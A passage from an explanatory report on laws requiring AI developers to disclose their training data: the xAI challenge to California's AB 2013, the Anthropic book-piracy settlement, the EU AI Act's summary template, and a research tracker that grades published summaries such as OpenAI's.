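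Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the ruling did not uphold AB 2013. California had also argued that xAI had no standing to sue, but Bernal rejected this because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that California had offered no interest except "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had called generally insufficient, and that he denied the injunction on speculation about what the state might later prove. This is a better argument than most of those in the original motion. Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify the law, yet Bernal counted the thin evidence against xAI.

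California answers that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and assess their limitations, and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. If the court accepted that argument, it would be hard to design a useful public disclosure that xAI would not oppose.

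Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court heard argument on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, but the legal test that the Ninth Circuit chooses could affect other disclosure laws. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, asks in its brief for a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Strict scrutiny could put more laws at risk. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the case could threaten AI transparency rules nationwide,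 even if the company does not win.

### Cost at the scale of trillions of words

xAI also objects to the work involved. It says it would have to find, catalog and summarize information about every dataset behind every model it has released, and that this gets more expensive for older models. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, so a developer may have to reconstruct the history of a model that few people still use, perhaps after the people who built it have left.

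That is a fair objection to applying the law retroactively. It is less convincing for new models, because developers can record what they use as they go. xAI tells the court that it chooses its data with great care and limits each employee's access to particular datasets, so it presumably has a record of what those datasets are.

The number of words matters less than it might seem. A program can count pages by web domain while processing the crawl, and to plan training, a developer must know roughly how much data it has. OLMoTrace showed that even the text itself can be searched at this scale. Slaughter and May expected many leading developers to already have much of the information for the EU template, though their lawyers and engineers would have to work together to fill it in.

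Some kinds of disclosure would be very expensive. To list the copyright owner of every web page, a developer would have to identify millions of authors, many of them anonymous, and work out who now holds the rights. Neither California nor the EU requires this. AB 2013 only requires developers to say whether the datasets include any protected material, and a developer with a general web crawl can answer yes without examining each page.

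### Lawsuits and the price of pirated books

Companies have less reason to admit that they fear being sued, and xAI's motion does not mention that fear. But Orr writes that copyright litigation has encouraged developers to be opaque, and *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows why.

In July 2024 Anthropic confirmed to the news outlet Proof News that it had used The Pile, which includes the pirated books in books3. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, cited this when they sued the company the following month. The lawsuit revealed that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, most of them from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and had later bought and scanned millions of print books, according to Judge William Alsup's order of June 2025.

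Alsup held that training on the authors' books and scanning the books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he refused to extend fair use to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and ordered a trial over them. Anthropic settled before the trial, in September 2025, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

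Disclosure can therefore be very expensive for a developer. A short confirmation about one public dataset helped start a lawsuit that uncovered far larger downloads. Yet Anthropic paid because of how it acquired the books, and under Alsup's reasoning a company that had bought all of them would have had a good defense. A wish to hide unlawful copying is not a good reason for the law to permit secrecy. The objection is stronger where the law is unsettled. Other judges may see fair use differently, and even a developer with a sound defense would have to pay to argue it in court. This supports Jernite's request for clearer rules alongside a duty to disclose.

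The case also shows that a court can make a developer disclose facts without any disclosure law, but this mainly helps people who are able to sue. The settlement covered far fewer books than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates and the class included only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. An author who had never registered a book got nothing from the settlement, and someone whose personal details were in the data would have had no claim in the case.

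Even those who can sue may have to fight for a full account of the training data. In a case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". xAI may soon face similar questions. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that the companies pirated books for training.

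### The privacy of people in the data

In 2024, the National AI Advisory Committee recorded a conflict between transparency and privacy, and full access does create one. Publishing a dataset like CommonPool in full would make it easier for strangers to find the passports and résumés in it. Membership access carries a smaller risk, though someone could still enter a sentence from another person's medical history and learn from a match that it was in the data.

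Neither risk is a reason to withhold a summary. A developer can state that its data includes personal information, and where it came from, without publishing anyone's details. To allow closer study, it can adopt safeguards like those for ROOTS. Keeping the data secret also does not undo its original collection.

xAI does not rely on the privacy of the people in its data. AB 2013 asks whether a developer's datasets include personal information, and xAI argues that if the state wants more than a yes or no, the extra detail would be xAI's own trade secret.

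## What have disclosure laws produced so far?

California and the EU both went ahead with their disclosure rules despite these objections, so companies have now published documents under both. The EU's rule is more detailed.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must write the summary using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on July 24, 2025, and make it public by the day the model goes on the market. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027.

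The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, describes the languages in the data, and ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so two datasets in the middle band can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data (material that another AI model generated) and anything else. The third covers what the provider did to respect text and data mining opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

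The second part matters most to outsiders, and the detail it requires varies by source. Providers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, it could leave out the name of a dataset with 290 billion tokens, or nearly three million novels at 100,000 tokens each. A pirated book collection like books3 would fall far below the threshold. For licensed data, the provider states only whether it has deals with rights holders and for which types of data. The Commission reasons that rights holders who signed deals already know about them, but a novelist whose publisher signed one may not.

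The Commission largely kept the AI Office's early proposal for web crawling. Providers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took from them, and smaller companies list fewer. This covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf, so a developer that gets all its web text from Common Crawl, which others compile, doesn't have to list any domains. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. That would be close to membership access for whole websites, but it is voluntary.

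### What happened to the blueprint

Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, the proposal on which Jernite advised, wanted considerably more.

| | 2024 blueprint | 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total tokens or works, number of datasets, size in gigabytes | One of three bands for each type of data |
| Datasets | Every dataset, with its purpose and its share of the total | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of most others |
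| Crawled websites | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data, and how the crawler chose pages | Top 10% of domains across all types, without weights |
| Licensed data | The source and the license, including whether it is exclusive | Whether deals exist, and for which types of data |
| Processing | Methods of filtering, labeling, sampling and anonymizing | General description of how the provider handles opt-outs and illegal content |

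The Commission's template kept the blueprint's structure. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso sees the blueprint's influence in the template's categories of data source, its coverage of every training stage, and its list of interests the summary should serve, from copyright and privacy to academic freedom. But Warso says the Commission "watered down" much of the substance under industry lobbying. The template also falls short of the universal minimum Jernite proposed in February 2024, which included the size and purpose of each dataset.

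The rule on domains is a partial exception. In a crawl the size of FineWeb, with about 4 million domains, the top 10% would be 400,000 domains, four times the blueprint's 100,000. Warso objects mainly to the lack of a separate list for each type of data. If text dominates a dataset, sites with a lot of text could fill the list and exclude the sites that supplied most of the video. The template doesn't specify how to compare the size of a video with that of an article, so a company can choose the measure that reveals least.

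### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 has no official form. A developer of generative AI must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, covering at least twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
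6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other processing, and the reason for it
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

This list includes the purpose of the datasets, which the EU template leaves out. But many of the topics need only a yes or no, and the law lets a developer answer for all its datasets together.

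The companies took advantage of that by publishing general statements, as OpenAI and xAI did, and Orr calls early compliance "broad and vague" at best. Even a fuller statement could leave out individual works. Popular AI explains that an illustrator might learn a dataset's name and when its data was collected, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

### From five summaries to eighty

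The EU duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year, and the largest companies mostly ignored it. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Warso and Keller looked for training data summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. They found only short passages in technical documents. GPT-5's was a single sentence that mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Warso and Keller suspected that each was waiting for another to publish first.

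In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages for these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, who also co-wrote the blueprint, works at Mozilla. As of January 12, 2026, they had found five summaries. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but didn't have its title. Microsoft answered the file's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

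That changed as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, three months after the model went on the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, more than seven months after that model's release. Both are marked as first versions. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2. The threat of fines is a likelier explanation for the timing than the work of preparing the documents, because the template had been available for a year. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before that model went on the market in September.

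The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the companies had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

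The AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grew out of the Dublin research, listed 80 summaries by December 2, 2026. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist, because companies publish them in many different places. Some of the 80 summaries are also nearly identical, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which differ mainly in dates, the amount of video and the models that generated synthetic data.

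### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI ticks the top size band for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These bands have no upper limit, so ten times as much data would fall in the same ones. OpenAI describes the material as multilingual, with strong English coverage, but does not list the languages.

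Under public datasets, OpenAI ticks text, images, video and audio, but names only Common Crawl, for text. If the list is complete, no public image dataset made up more than 3% of the public image data, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 such datasets. The same applies to audio and to video. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it used, so a reader cannot tell whether it used dozens of small ones or left out large ones.

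On the template, providers then tick yes or no to show whether they have commercial licensing deals with rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. It says it has "broad partnerships" that may include rights to display content or access to private archives. For private datasets from other parties, it answers yes but describes them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

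In the section on crawling, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the oldest material or the 2013 date refers to something other than collection. The summary for GPT-5.5 gives 2018 as the start, and OpenAI explains neither date.

The template next requires domain names, in the form "example.com". OpenAI instead lists kinds of site, such as technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". The European Commission's notice and *General FAQ* both call for names, so citing the notice's description of the list as being in "summarised narrative form" would be a weak defense.

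OpenAI discloses more about its own products. It says it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, unless users opt out. It also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, but does not identify the other companies' models it used.

The novelist from the earlier example would get a few leads. She could search Common Crawl for her publisher's site, and the publisher could block GPTBot in its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid. OpenAI also says it uses a US government list of piracy sites "as a signal" when it excludes websites. But document-sharing services can also host pirated books, and without the names of those services she wouldn't know where to look.

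### How the tracker grades them

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus, a family of open language models, is a PDF that follows the template closely and marks the sections that do not apply. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as an example for other providers. Hugging Face published its summary for SmolLM3 as an interactive web page. It discloses the public datasets well, but Blankvoort and colleagues found it hard to save a copy.

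Their method breaks the template into 242 small checks. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second person reviews the result. Questions about data sources carry more weight than routine ones. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score covers how easily people can find and understand the information. The researchers average the scores within each section of the summary, then across sections, to get two letter grades. They leave out questions that do not apply to a model.

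These are the scores in the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with transparency before usefulness:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grades | C+ / D+ | A / A+ | B+ / B+ |
| Overall scores | 66 / 47 | 90 / 97 | 81 / 85 |
| Public datasets | 46 / 7 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Crawled data | 73 / 24 | 100 / not applicable | 100 / not applicable |
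| Synthetic and other data | 89 / 70 | 100 / not applicable | 60 / 0 |

The overall grades overstate the gap somewhat, because many of the hard questions did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3. The public datasets row is a fairer comparison, since all three used such datasets, and the gap is even wider there. OpenAI could have named its public datasets, as the other two did, without revealing anything about its private data.

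Some of the scores also reflect form more than substance. SmolLM3 got zero for the usefulness of its section on synthetic data because Hugging Face left out one field and put the answer in the next. OpenAI scored 73 for transparency about crawling without naming any domains. A low grade does not prove a violation, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that go beyond the minimum.

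The grades are still useful for comparing companies. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either measure. Microsoft's Phi-4 file still has a D and an F. Two small models from the French company Pleias got the best grades, A+ on both measures.

### Who checks, and what changes

Besides the specification gap, Shen and colleagues warn of an enforcement gap between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. They also warn of an impact gap between publishing information and changing how developers behave or what the public understands.

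The EU's AI Office could close part of the enforcement gap, because it can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of the faults in OpenAI's summary would be easy to pursue, since the office can spot a missing domain list or an invented third box without seeing any training data.

Checking whether an answer is true is much harder. Under the European Commission's notice, the AI Office is to supervise the summaries without checking whether a provider used specific content. The Dublin researchers can compare a summary with the template and other public documents, but their "correctness" grades cannot be based on a comparison with the training data. The complaint and whistleblower tools that Mätzler describes may help, since employees might know what their company left out.

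California's AB 2013 is weaker on enforcement. It sets no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to check the statements. The attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company the size of OpenAI, those penalties would matter only if a court counted a great many violations.

There is less evidence about impact. The EU rule has clearly led companies to publish more documents, but OpenAI's near-identical summaries give no sign that the rule changed how the company collects data. Disclosure might also change public understanding. Open Future suspects that all the major developers train on nearly the same public web data, but OpenAI's list of website types is too vague to test this. Warso and Keller argue that if domain lists confirmed it, policymakers might focus less on how each company acquired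 its data and more on sharing the profits with the people who supply it.

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a baseline for measuring later change, particularly in companies' openness about data acquisition and data characteristics, two areas Orr identifies as weak. It came out just before AB 2013 took effect and eight months before EU enforcement began, so its low scores cannot show that either law failed.
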